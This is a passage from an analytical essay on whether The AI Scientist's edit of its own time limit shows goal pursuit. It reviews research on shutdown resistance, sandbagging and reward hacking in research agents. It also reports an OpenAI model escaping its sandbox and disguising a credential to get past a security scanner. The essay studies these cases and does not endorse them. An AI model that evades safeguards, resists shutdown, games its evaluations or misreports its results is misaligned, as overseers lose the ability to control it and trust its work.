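A habit learned through reinforcement learning would look similar but have a different origin. If training rewards code for passing tests, it also rewards any change that removes whatever made the test fail. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, study this with coding tasks that a model can pass without solving the problem, by rewriting the code that evaluates it. A model could carry such a habit into a research loop that gives no rewards. Outsiders don't know how much of this training the models inside The AI Scientist had.

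These explanations overlap, because a model could have learned to repair errors through imitation or training rewards. Those two explain where the tendency came from, while error repair explains what the edit was for. Training can also produce deliberate behaviour. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems usually came across such shortcuts by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how people evaluate them and then take the shortcut on purpose. So even if the edit can be traced to training, it could still have served a goal.

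Alexander accepts Koppel's account but worries that such accounts are too easy to find. People stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence once a machine could play it by brute-force search, and he expects signs of danger to be dismissed in the same way. A program that edits its own code to remove a restriction was supposed to be one of those signs, but when one appeared, it looked like a quirk of the set-up. His worry is reasonable, because everything a computer does has some dull mechanism behind it, including any real pursuit of a goal. The error-repair explanation therefore has to predict the model's behavior better than goal pursuit does, and pointing out that the model was responding to an error message isn't enough to show that.

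### Whether the reason matters

The commenter who compared the model to a junior engineer also offered a reply on Mowshowitz's behalf. The model tried to remove a limit that people had put there, and on this view that is misaligned behaviour whether the model understood the limit or just treated it as an obstacle to a passing result.

This is right for whoever runs the computer. They need a limit that a program cannot remove, whether by mistake or on purpose, because an accidental removal can do as much harm as a deliberate one.

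But the reason affects what the system will do next. If the developers move the limit into the harness, a model that was repairing an error will probably try another repair, such as training for fewer steps. A model that was after more time may look for another way to get it, such as splitting a long experiment into runs that each stay under the limit. The reason matters even more for the claim that choosing experiments makes a predictor agentic, because a careless repair doesn't support that claim. Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that whether the edit was an example of convergent instrumental goals depends largely on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

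### How much one edit should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the edit should count. Let $G$ stand for goal pursuit, $R$ for error repair and $E$ for the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence. The second compares how likely the evidence is under each explanation. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. For now, error repair stands in for every explanation other than goal pursuit.

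Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model is pursuing more time, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a model with this goal responds to a time-out by raising the limit with probability 0.5, and a model that only repairs errors does so with probability 0.3. If the model raises the limit, the odds become 1/9 × 0.5/0.3, or about 0.185, which is a probability of about 16%. Raising the limit is only weak evidence of the goal, because a model that only repairs errors would do it more than half as often.

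An edit made despite a clear prohibition would be much stronger evidence of goal pursuit. If the probability of such an edit is 0.4 under goal pursuit and 0.04 under error repair, seeing one raises the odds tenfold and the probability of goal pursuit from 10% to about 53%.

| What we learn | Probability under goal pursuit | Probability under error repair | Chance of goal pursuit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
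| The model raised the limit after a time-out | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16% |
| The model did something else after a time-out | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7% |
| The model raised the limit at least once in ten time-outs | 0.999 | 0.972 | 10% |
| The model raised the limit despite a clear prohibition | 0.4 | 0.04 | 53% |

The third row is perhaps closest to what we know about The AI Scientist, since the developers gave no count of time-outs. If there were ten, and the model's responses were independent, at least one edit was almost certain under either explanation, so hearing about it should hardly change anyone's mind. A full count of one edit and two ordinary repairs would instead lower the 10% to just under 9%.

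A reader's conclusion also depends on their initial estimate. The ordinary edit would move a reader who began at 50% to about 63%, but one who began at 10% to only 16%. Much of the disagreement between alarmed and unimpressed readers may have existed before either group heard of Sakana AI.

The 53% also depends on leaving out other explanations. Suppose the nine parts against goal pursuit are eight parts ordinary error repair and one part trained habit, and that the habit leads to the forbidden edit with probability 0.3. After a forbidden edit, the chance of goal pursuit is then 0.4/(0.4 + 8 × 0.04 + 0.3), or about 39%, and the chance of habit is about 29%, so even a flagrant violation needs follow-up tests.

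### Tests that would separate the explanations

A researcher could give a model the same slow experiment many times, change one feature of the situation, and compare how often the model raises the limit.

An obvious first test is to forbid the edit. The prompt would say that two hours is a fixed condition of the research and that experiments must fit within it. If the model had misunderstood, the edits should stop. A model that repairs errors should mostly turn to other repairs. A model pursuing a goal might continue or stop, because it could have the goal of finishing the experiment but give priority to obeying the instruction, so stopping would not rule out a goal. If the edits continue, the main candidate explanations are goal pursuit and a trained habit.

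The researcher could instead make the edit useless by telling the model that the harness will stop every run at two hours whatever the script says. A model trying to get more time for its experiment would then have no reason to change the script's time limit, though imitation or habit might still lead a model to change it. Error repair should also stop if the model understands that the time-out will recur. To separate error repair from goal pursuit, the researcher could add a setting that hides the time-out message without extending the run. A model trying only to remove the error would have reason to use that setting, but a model trying to finish the experiment would not.

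Offering the model an equally easy speed-up would test what kind of goal it has. Suppose changing one line in the script makes training twice as fast without affecting the results. A model whose goal is only to finish would have no reason to prefer a longer time limit to the speed-up, while one whose goal is computing time itself should still prefer the longer limit. The AI Scientist may have had no such easy alternative, so its choice is weak evidence about its goal. Effort may well matter, since *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a preliminary investigation of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing simple games, describes their shortcuts as a kind of cost-benefit analysis.

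Koppel's account makes its clearest prediction when there is no error message. The harness could stop the run at two hours and return the partial results without reporting an error or asking for a fix. The log would still show that training had stopped at 7,200 seconds with half the steps to go. A system that only repairs errors would have no error to respond to, but one that is keeping track of its experiment may notice that the results are incomplete and extend the limit.

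Finally, the researcher could put more steps between the edit and its benefit. The model might learn while planning that its first experiment takes ten minutes but its fourth needs three hours. If it raised the time limit before the first experiment, that would suggest it was planning for the later one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) similarly links multi-step tasks into chains of different lengths to approximate longer projects. The tasks offer shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with an evaluation function.

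| Explanation | Edit forbidden | Edit useless | Easy speed-up available | No error message | Pay-off several steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of more time for the task | Depends on the weight of the instruction | Stops | Either change will do | Continues | Edits in advance |
| Error repair | Mostly stops | Stops, if the model understands | Either change will do | Stops | Waits for the time-out |
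| Misread instruction | Stops | Depends on the model's aim | Depends on the model's aim | Depends on the model's aim | Depends on the model's aim |
| Imitation of programmers | Becomes rarer | May continue | Picks the more common fix | Becomes rarer | Rare |
| Habit from training | May continue | May continue | Picks what training rewarded | Becomes rarer | Rare |

The pattern across the tests would be stronger evidence than any single result. If a model raised the limit in advance and without an error message, and stopped once it learned that the edit had no effect, goal pursuit would explain this much better than rival explanations would. The reverse pattern would be less conclusive, since a model could have a goal and still plan badly for it.

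### The shutdown dispute

Researchers have already run tests like these on a different behaviour. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment. Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that moving on to the next one would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

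The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have been unsure which instruction took priority, because they had also been told to solve the problems and a shutdown would prevent that. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the second possibility in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times and recorded how often the model complied immediately.

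| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because a system that wanted to survive should resist more when it faces replacement, and should resist even after finishing its work. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied with the clarified instructions in all 500 runs. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

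The 7% in the first row makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around the file system before complying. Palisade counted only successful resistance. The researchers' clearer instructions stated which instruction took priority and also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes stopped acting, believing that a shutdown required this. Some of the improvement may have come from that explanation. A perfect score over 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

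Palisade's clarifications worked less well. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. According to Thorstad, Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when an instruction put shutdown above every other instruction. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up and also found it less effective than theirs. They saw this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording, which would be surprising if a strong survival drive caused the behaviour.

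Thorstad adds that we can't learn much about systems that could cause a catastrophe from Palisade's task or its single study, and that most of the resistance despite clear instructions came from one model. That is fair, but the point about one model applies only when instructions were given. Without them, three models from two companies resisted most of the time.

Two commenters on the Google DeepMind post disagreed about how to interpret the models' behavior, and the experiments couldn't settle the question. One argued that the models had in fact reasoned instrumentally, inferring that a shutdown would prevent them from completing their task and acting to stop the shutdown. On this view, a clear instruction makes the models comply because they give instructions more weight, but their underlying reasoning doesn't change. The other commenter called this "narrow" instrumental convergence, which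 depends on the task a model has just received, and distinguished it from a general tendency toward self-preservation that persists across tasks. He was much less worried about the narrow kind, since whoever writes the prompt can add a constraint. The first commenter replied that the distinction offers little comfort if a model can rediscover the same useful steps every time it gets a new task.

The same distinction applies to the time limit. The AI Scientist might have sought more time only because its current experiment needed it, or it might tend to acquire computing time in any task. The shutdown experiments suggest that a researcher could test this by letting the model finish its experiment, then asking it to tidy up the script while it can still change the time limit. If it sought time only to finish the experiment, it has no reason to raise the limit now. Testing for the narrower goal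 of finishing the current experiment requires the other experiments, because a model that obeys a prohibition may still have a goal from the prompt that the prohibition outweighed.

### Where such tests can mislead

A change to the prompt often alters more than the researcher intended. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a document saying it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model can score close to 100%, but in about 60% of runs it got half or fewer of the answers right, as if it were failing on purpose in order to be deployed. The instructions had also said that the test would determine whether the model could be deployed, and its reasoning suggested that it took this as a request to score low. Two rewritten versions, meant to make the intention clearer, cut the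 share of low-scoring runs to 6.5% and 4.2%. With o3, the share fell from 31.6% to zero.

Confusion is probably the best explanation, at least for DeepSeek R1. But both new versions also included signs that the passage about deployment was not meant for models to read, so they may have made the consequences seem less relevant as well as clarifying the request. Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised this work, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation of their view of the shutdown case.

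In the companion piece *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson call careful changes to the prompt or environment their most effective way to check an explanation, and raise the same difficulty of knowing what a change really altered. They also show that removing one factor at a time can miss other causes. In one scenario, the language model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's fundraising email and discovered that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. It disclosed this or raised concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling details lowered the rate to 35%, and it approached zero only when the researchers removed several other factors too. A limit edit could likewise have several causes, such as an error message that prompts a repair and a training habit that makes this particular repair likely.

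The model's explanations of its own behavior were unreliable in that scenario. They listed many motives at once, and the motive listed most often was not the one with the largest effect. So the AI Scientist's note about addressing "the timeout issue" is what we would expect if Koppel is right, but it doesn't prove that he is.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by first searching for prompts that produce the behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) calls this circular analysis. Suppose a researcher tries twenty prompts, each of which leads to a limit edit in 10% of runs, and runs each one ten times. By luck, one prompt produces four edits. If she picks that prompt, adds a prohibition and sees only one edit in the next ten runs, she may credit the prohibition, but she should have expected one edit in ten without it. Anyone who reconstructed the exact conditions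 behind Sakana AI's screenshot would face this problem, because they would be choosing those conditions only for having produced an edit.

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to avoid the problem by randomly varying twelve factors. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 settings where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they should influence a system pursuing a goal. These included whether the action would work, whether humans would review it, and whether the model's goal conflicted with theirs. The other six included explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and incidental details such as the date.

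The strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that having a stated goal and having a goal that conflicted with people's aims each multiplied the odds of a disapproved action by roughly 1.5. For a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs, either factor alone would raise the rate to about 14%. Whether the action would work was not among the four factors with the largest effects, although it is the factor most like the test of making an edit to the limit useless.

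These results fit neither a pure goal-seeker nor a system that only follows the wording of its prompt. The even split depends partly on which twelve factors the researchers chose, and UK AISI notes that a goal conflict might matter only because it draws attention to the opportunity to misbehave. The settings were mostly office tasks such as sorting email, so the figures can't replace the made-up probabilities for a time limit. To measure those probabilities, someone would have to vary the time limit in a research loop, over enough runs to include many time-outs.

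## Other research systems that interfered with their own tests

The AI Scientist's limit edit is a single, poorly documented event, but several other research systems have done similar things, and some of those cases are much better recorded. This behaviour is generally called *specification gaming*, though many researchers call it reward hacking. It means that a system meets the letter of a task or score but misses what its designers wanted. In research systems, it has distorted which experiments get run and reported, the scores they receive, and the conditions under which they run.

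### Choosing and reporting experiments

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled tests on version 2 of The AI Scientist and on Agent Laboratory, a system that carries out research projects with as much human help as the user chooses. They invented a task that the language models could not have seen in training, in which a hidden rule determines whether the right answer for a row of coloured shapes is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The researchers mention no explicit ban on the faults they were looking for, so the tests concern what the systems do when shortcuts are not forbidden.

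In the first test, a system had to choose four of twenty datasets for testing its method. The datasets came in five levels of difficulty, but the system saw only random code names and the best accuracy that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each. Version 2 of The AI Scientist chose datasets from the easiest level 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the earlier results from the prompt, that share fell to 18%, about what random choice would give. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, whatever those datasets were.

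Version 2's preference isn't an especially good way to get flattering results, though it looks like that of a researcher who wants them. If the best earlier method got 95% right, a new one can improve on it by at most 5 points, whereas a hard dataset leaves far more room. The model may just have favoured the names with high numbers next to them. It made these choices while writing its proposals, before running any experiments, so their results can't have caused the bias.

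The second test looked for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the true rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of them, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used information from the test data. Neither system showed this sign of leakage. But in 5 of its 20 runs, version 2 used only part of the data or made up a dataset, although the prompt included code for loading the full set. Four of those five runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of its 20 runs and gave faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log. Its papers did not disclose the change, and neither did some of version 2's.

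This is perhaps the case most similar to The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit. Agent Laboratory made its experiment faster, as The AI Scientist's developers had wanted their system to do, but it did so by replacing the data, which made the result worthless for its purpose. A system can therefore spoil an experiment in order to stay within its time limit.

The third test offered two equally justified measures of success, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers then added errors to the test data that made one measure look worse, to see whether a system would report only the other. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the prompt. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which that measure looked worse. Version 2 usually reported both, but in 16 of its 40 runs it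 used some other measure instead. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

The last test bears most directly on how a system selects experiments. Both systems compare several candidate experiments and build on the one they judge best. The researchers took sets of five candidates in which the one with the best results on the training and validation data (the latter is used to tune a method) also had the best test result. They then reversed the test results and changed nothing else. Before the reversal, version 2 picked the top candidate in 82% of trials and never picked the bottom one. Afterwards, it picked the former top candidate in 31.5% of trials and the former bottom one in 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction but by less, with its selection of the former bottom candidate rising from 1% to 10%.

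Choosing a method by its test score is a serious fault, because test data is supposed to show how the method performs on examples that weren't used to choose it. Someone who tries a hundred methods and reports the best test score will usually report a lucky one. But the designers had given the selector the test results, and two lines of ordinary code that picked the highest score would have made the same mistake. The result shows a closed loop optimizing for a bad target, but it gives little reason to think that the model inside had a goal of its own.

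These faults are hard to detect from the finished papers. Luo and colleagues had another language model look for them, and it was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

### Raising the score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, searches for computer programs that solve mathematical problems. A language model drafts a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and the model then writes variations. FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on one line. In some cases, it found larger sets than mathematicians had known.

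The system also found ways to cheat, which Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, described for *AI Finds A Way*. Some programs altered inputs that they were only meant to read. Others returned unusual kinds of output that the evaluator scored wrongly. One program located the stored correct answer that the evaluator would compare with its output, and changed that answer to something easier to match. Novikov doesn't say how often any of this happened or mention a rule against it.

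A person who cheated in that last way would have to know exactly what they were doing, but hill climbing could account for FunSearch's cheating. In hill climbing, a system makes many small changes and keeps those that raise the score. Novikov calls the models of the time very simple and attributes FunSearch's creativity on the cap set problem to this process. FunSearch did choose which program to try next, but it did so to get a higher score and had no hypothesis to test.

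Sakana AI had a similar problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025. The system uses a language model to produce variations of machine-learning code and an evolutionary search to keep those that run faster on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) reports that an outside user examined some of the programs and found that the system had effectively evaluated its own work. The company then acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that a flaw in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the check for correct answers "in a number of cases".

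The published figure is no more precise than that. The search was supposed to reward programs that were both fast and correct, but a program could easily be fast once it escaped the correctness requirement. The consequences were worse than those of the limit edit, which the developers noticed themselves. Here they published the inflated results, and outsiders found the error.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which came partly from Sakana AI, applies this kind of search to the coding system itself. The search starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools. The agent reads the logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement, and edits its own program to add it. The new version is tested on the same benchmark and joins an archive if it still works. The search then picks another agent from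 the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on one benchmark, up from 20%, and 30.7% on another, up from 14.2%. The language models' weights did not change, so the gains came from changes to the tools and procedures around them. In a loose sense, each new version of the agent is an experiment on whether a particular change helps, and the language model chooses that experiment after reading earlier results.

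Zhang and colleagues state their key assumption that a higher benchmark score means a better coder, and that a better coder will be better at improving itself. An agent that raised its score dishonestly would break this assumption but would still be more likely to have descendants. They therefore had good reason to put the archive and the rule for choosing agents outside the code that an agent can edit.

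### Changing the conditions of a run

In the next two cases, a language model worked on a task for a long time and interfered with the set-up around it. The best-known figures come from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In June 2025, METR reported that recent models were exploiting flaws in their tests. Much of its evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. According to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), METR found that OpenAI's o3 exploited such flaws in 30.4% of its RE-Bench runs.

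The figure depends heavily on the tasks. The Decoder reports that METR's three-week test of o3 before its release found such behaviour in only about 1 to 2% of test cases. Even within RE-Bench, it was more common on some tasks than others. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* set out to study the task where it was most common, in which a model has to make a training script run faster while keeping the resulting model the same. The honest solution was to speed up slow code.

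A model working on a task with a score can try changes and measure their effect, so it chooses experiments, though mainly to improve the score. METR's tests did not train o3 further, so any tendency it had to take shortcuts came from its earlier training and from the prompt, which gave it a scored task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which the company was using internally. One of its jobs was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training, presumably after many experiments. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules said to submit them on the public site GitHub.

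The model followed the contest's rules. Its sandbox blocked access to the outside world, so it spent about an hour finding a weakness and then got the submission through. Earlier models had also tried to submit, but gave up when they couldn't get out. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen and used the idea.

In a second case, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

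OpenAI paused the model's internal use after incidents like these, but does not say how many there were or exactly what training had rewarded. Two of its observations make it less clear that the model was acting as a determined agent. First, OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember made them behave well for longer, so the model may have lost track of the instruction about Slack rather than decided to override it. Second, some of the model's unwanted actions seemed to serve no purpose. In one later replay, it found that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason.

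### Lucky programs and reasoned shortcuts

FunSearch and the long-horizon model both got around the people who had set the task, but probably in quite different ways. In FunSearch, a search outside the model tried large numbers of programs and kept the winners. No single draft had to come from a plan. If each draft has a probability $p$ of containing a working cheat by accident, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent drafts contains one is

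$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose $p$, the chance that any one draft cheats, is one in ten thousand. The chance that at least one draft cheats is then 0.8% among 80 drafts, 63% among 10,000, and almost 100% among 100,000. Once a cheat appears and scores well, the search keeps it and generates variations on it, so a rare accident can soon dominate the later drafts. The cheat looks cunning to an observer who sees only the winning program.

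Rare accidents don't explain o3's behavior. Each run would need about 3,600 independent drafts, with something outside the model picking out the cheat, to reach a rate of 30% per run. The model must have had a much stronger tendency to produce these shortcuts. For the long-horizon model, there is also a written record of the obstacle, the reason for the next step, and the new attempt.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an intermediate case because it combines an outer search with changes proposed by a language model. The search produces only 80 new agents, so a one-in-ten-thousand accident is unlikely to occur. Each new agent begins with a language model reading logs and proposing a change. If such a system tampered with its score, the idea would more likely have come from the model than from chance, and the search would then have spread it.

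To find out whether a cheat comes from the model or from the search around it, a researcher could give the model the same task many times outside the search, without selecting the highest-scoring results. A cheat that the search had found by luck would nearly disappear, but one that the model tends to produce would remain. The AI Scientist's 2024 edit to its time limit doesn't look like the product of an outer search, because version 1 of the system allowed at most a handful of repairs per experiment and had no archive of high-scoring scripts.

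Reinforcement learning blurs this contrast because it is itself an outer search. It happens before anyone uses the model and can favour outputs that score well by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully for this reason. A shortcut that the model found by chance in training may later appear in its output as fluent reasoning.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. They trained versions of o3 on different beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested what the model did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its original training progressed. A blind habit of writing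 certain kinds of code should not depend on what the model believes about its grader. The experiment is therefore better evidence of acting for the sake of an outcome than any number of surprising programs, although the outcome is a good grade and not more time or computing power.

Interpreting the models' own words requires more caution. Rogero reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI models, during training, called their plan a "hack" and discussed making a check always succeed. This suggests they could tell the shortcut from the intended solution. But he also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. *AI Finds A Way* also notes that whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour is still an open question.

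### Silence about a rule, and breach of one

The cases also differ in what each system had been told. The following table compares them. For Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, it shows the test with reversed results.

| System | What selected or rewarded its work | How often | Had anyone forbidden it? | Was it choosing experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | A language model that saw test results | Bottom candidate chosen in 49% of trials | No ban mentioned | Yes |
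| Agent Laboratory | A score that took test results into account | Bottom candidate chosen in 10% of trials | No ban mentioned | Yes |
| FunSearch | An automatic evaluator | Not reported | No ban mentioned | Only which program to try next |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Speed, with a check for correct answers | "A number of cases" | No ban mentioned | Only which program to try next |
| o3 in METR's tests | Earlier training, and a task with a score | 30.4% of RE-Bench runs | In some tests | Yes, to improve a score |
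| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Not disclosed in detail | Not reported | Yes, but a second instruction conflicted | Yes, in the speedrun |

A system can't show that it is willing to break a rule that nobody has stated. A misunderstanding or a loophole in the evaluator could explain most of the behaviour in the first four rows. The limit edit is in the same category, because the released prompts never mention the limit.

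METR tried stating the rule. It added different sentences to the same task, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may well be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if METR had run each prompt twenty times, and in that case the gap between 95% and 80% is only three runs. The starting rate of 80% is also far above o3's average on RE-Bench, so METR probably already knew that shortcuts were common on this task. Still, none of the additions came close to stopping the behaviour.

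Misread instructions are a poor explanation for this behavior. In the shutdown experiments, stating the priorities clearly made some models comply fully, whereas here a plain request not to cheat made little or no difference. The main remaining explanations are that the model was pursuing a high score or following a strong habit from training. The model may still not have classified what it was doing as cheating, which would fit the justifications Thaman found. But Rogero reports that models sometimes break such instructions while referring to them in their reasoning, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely in those cases.

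The long-horizon model's submission to GitHub is not a clear-cut breach, because the model had two conflicting instructions and followed one of them. A misread instruction could explain why it chose GitHub over Slack, but less easily explains why it spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox, which neither instruction asked for. The disguised credential is stronger evidence, because no competing instruction told the model to get past the scanner and the model said why it disguised the credential.

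In both incidents, the model also looked for another route when one was closed, a mark of agency that the single edit in 2024 lacked. Rogero lists further examples. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on those tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had blocked the models' unauthorised use of an internal system, and the models had found a new way to use it.

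### What the newer cases imply about 2024

Together, the later cases make goal pursuit a much more credible explanation for what some recent models do. The models kept trying after setbacks and went ahead despite instructions, and in the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research they changed their behaviour according to what they believed the grader wanted. Even if these behaviours are habits from training, a habit of finding new routes, persisting for an hour and acting on beliefs about the result is hard to distinguish from a goal, and the distinction may matter little for most safety purposes.

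These goals seem to have been narrow, mostly to complete the task at hand or score well on it. The evidence doesn't show that the models sought time or computing power for general use. Greater capability doesn't reliably make the problem worse, either. Rogero cites one benchmark on which more capable models cheated less and two on which they generally cheated more, though each of those two had one model family as an exception.

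Using these findings to explain the limit edit would be a mistake. The AI Scientist used older models in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores. Thaman's results, as Rogero summarises them, associate that kind of training with more reward hacking. OpenAI says that previous models would simply stop and return to the user when they met a barrier in their sandbox. If persistence past such barriers is recent, finding it in a 2026 model is weak evidence about a 2024 one.

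The newer cases can change the starting probability in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, but they can't make the edit more informative. Someone who concludes from them that language models in general are more goal-directed than they had thought might start at 15% instead of 10%. With the same made-up likelihoods, the edit would then raise their estimate to about 23% instead of 16%.

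## Whether the evidence carries over to a predictor with an experiment selector

To count as a warning about the Scientist AI, The AI Scientist's limit edit has to tell us something about a different kind of machine, a predictor with an experiment selector attached. An argument from one system to the other could go as follows:

1. The core of The AI Scientist was a predictor without goals.
2. Inside the loop, it selected experiments.
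3. There it acted for the sake of a goal, as the limit edit shows.
4. Selecting experiments caused it to act that way.
5. A probabilistic predictor with an experiment selector is similar in the respect that matters.
6. Therefore it would become agentic too.

This is an argument by analogy, so each premise has to be likely but doesn't have to be certain. Only the claim that the model selected experiments is clearly likely.

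### The core had preferences before it entered the loop

The models inside The AI Scientist, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, were not goal-free predictors, because their developers had trained them to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters liked. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe these two kinds of training as the usual way a language model becomes goal-directed.

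A model that training has pushed towards completing tasks could lengthen a time limit without acquiring a new goal in the loop, because removing whatever stops a task helps complete it. The argument therefore gains little from the narrower claim that nobody had trained these models to lengthen time limits, though that claim may be true.

Running an untuned model in the same loop wouldn't be a clean test either. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained only to predict human text may pick up human drives by imitation. If such a model raised the limit, we wouldn't know whether the loop had given it a goal or it was just continuing the text as a programmer would.

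The Scientist AI's designers hope to avoid this problem by preparing the training data differently. They would record a forum post that advises readers to raise a time-out as the fact that somebody gave this advice. The predictor would then estimate separately whether the advice is sound. Training would not reward it for writing a similar post, whereas the language models in the automated scientists of 2024 learned to write such posts.

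### Which choice led to the edit

Version 1 of The AI Scientist selected experiments, at least within a single research idea. But it chose the experiment before the harness ran it, stopped it at the two-hour limit and prompted the model for a fix. A model would get the same prompt if a person had chosen the experiment, so it isn't obvious what the earlier choice contributed to the model's response.

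In a broad sense, changing a time limit is a choice about how to run an experiment. But if selecting experiments includes such changes, then the claim that it caused the edit means little more than that the model made the edit.

The claim that the model acted for a goal is also weak. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the edit raises the probability of goal pursuit only from 10% to 16%. A defender could instead cite a stronger case, such as the OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. Goal pursuit is more credible there, but OpenAI built that model to work by itself for very long periods, which makes it even less like a predictor without goals. Choosing cases with better evidence of goal pursuit therefore makes it harder to apply the findings to such a predictor.

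### Choosing experiments and being able to edit their conditions

To find out whether selecting experiments causes interference, we can compare systems that select them with systems that don't. The comparison also has to account for whether a system can edit the conditions of its experiments, because a system that can't edit them won't change a limit, whatever its goals are.

| | Cannot edit the conditions | Can edit the conditions |
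|---|---|---|
| Chooses experiments | Adam, Bayesian optimisers in automated laboratories, Coscientist's reaction test: no edits | The AI Scientist, version 1: attempted limit edits |
| Does not choose experiments | A language model that answers one question: no edits | Coding agents told to pass given tests: some alter the tests |

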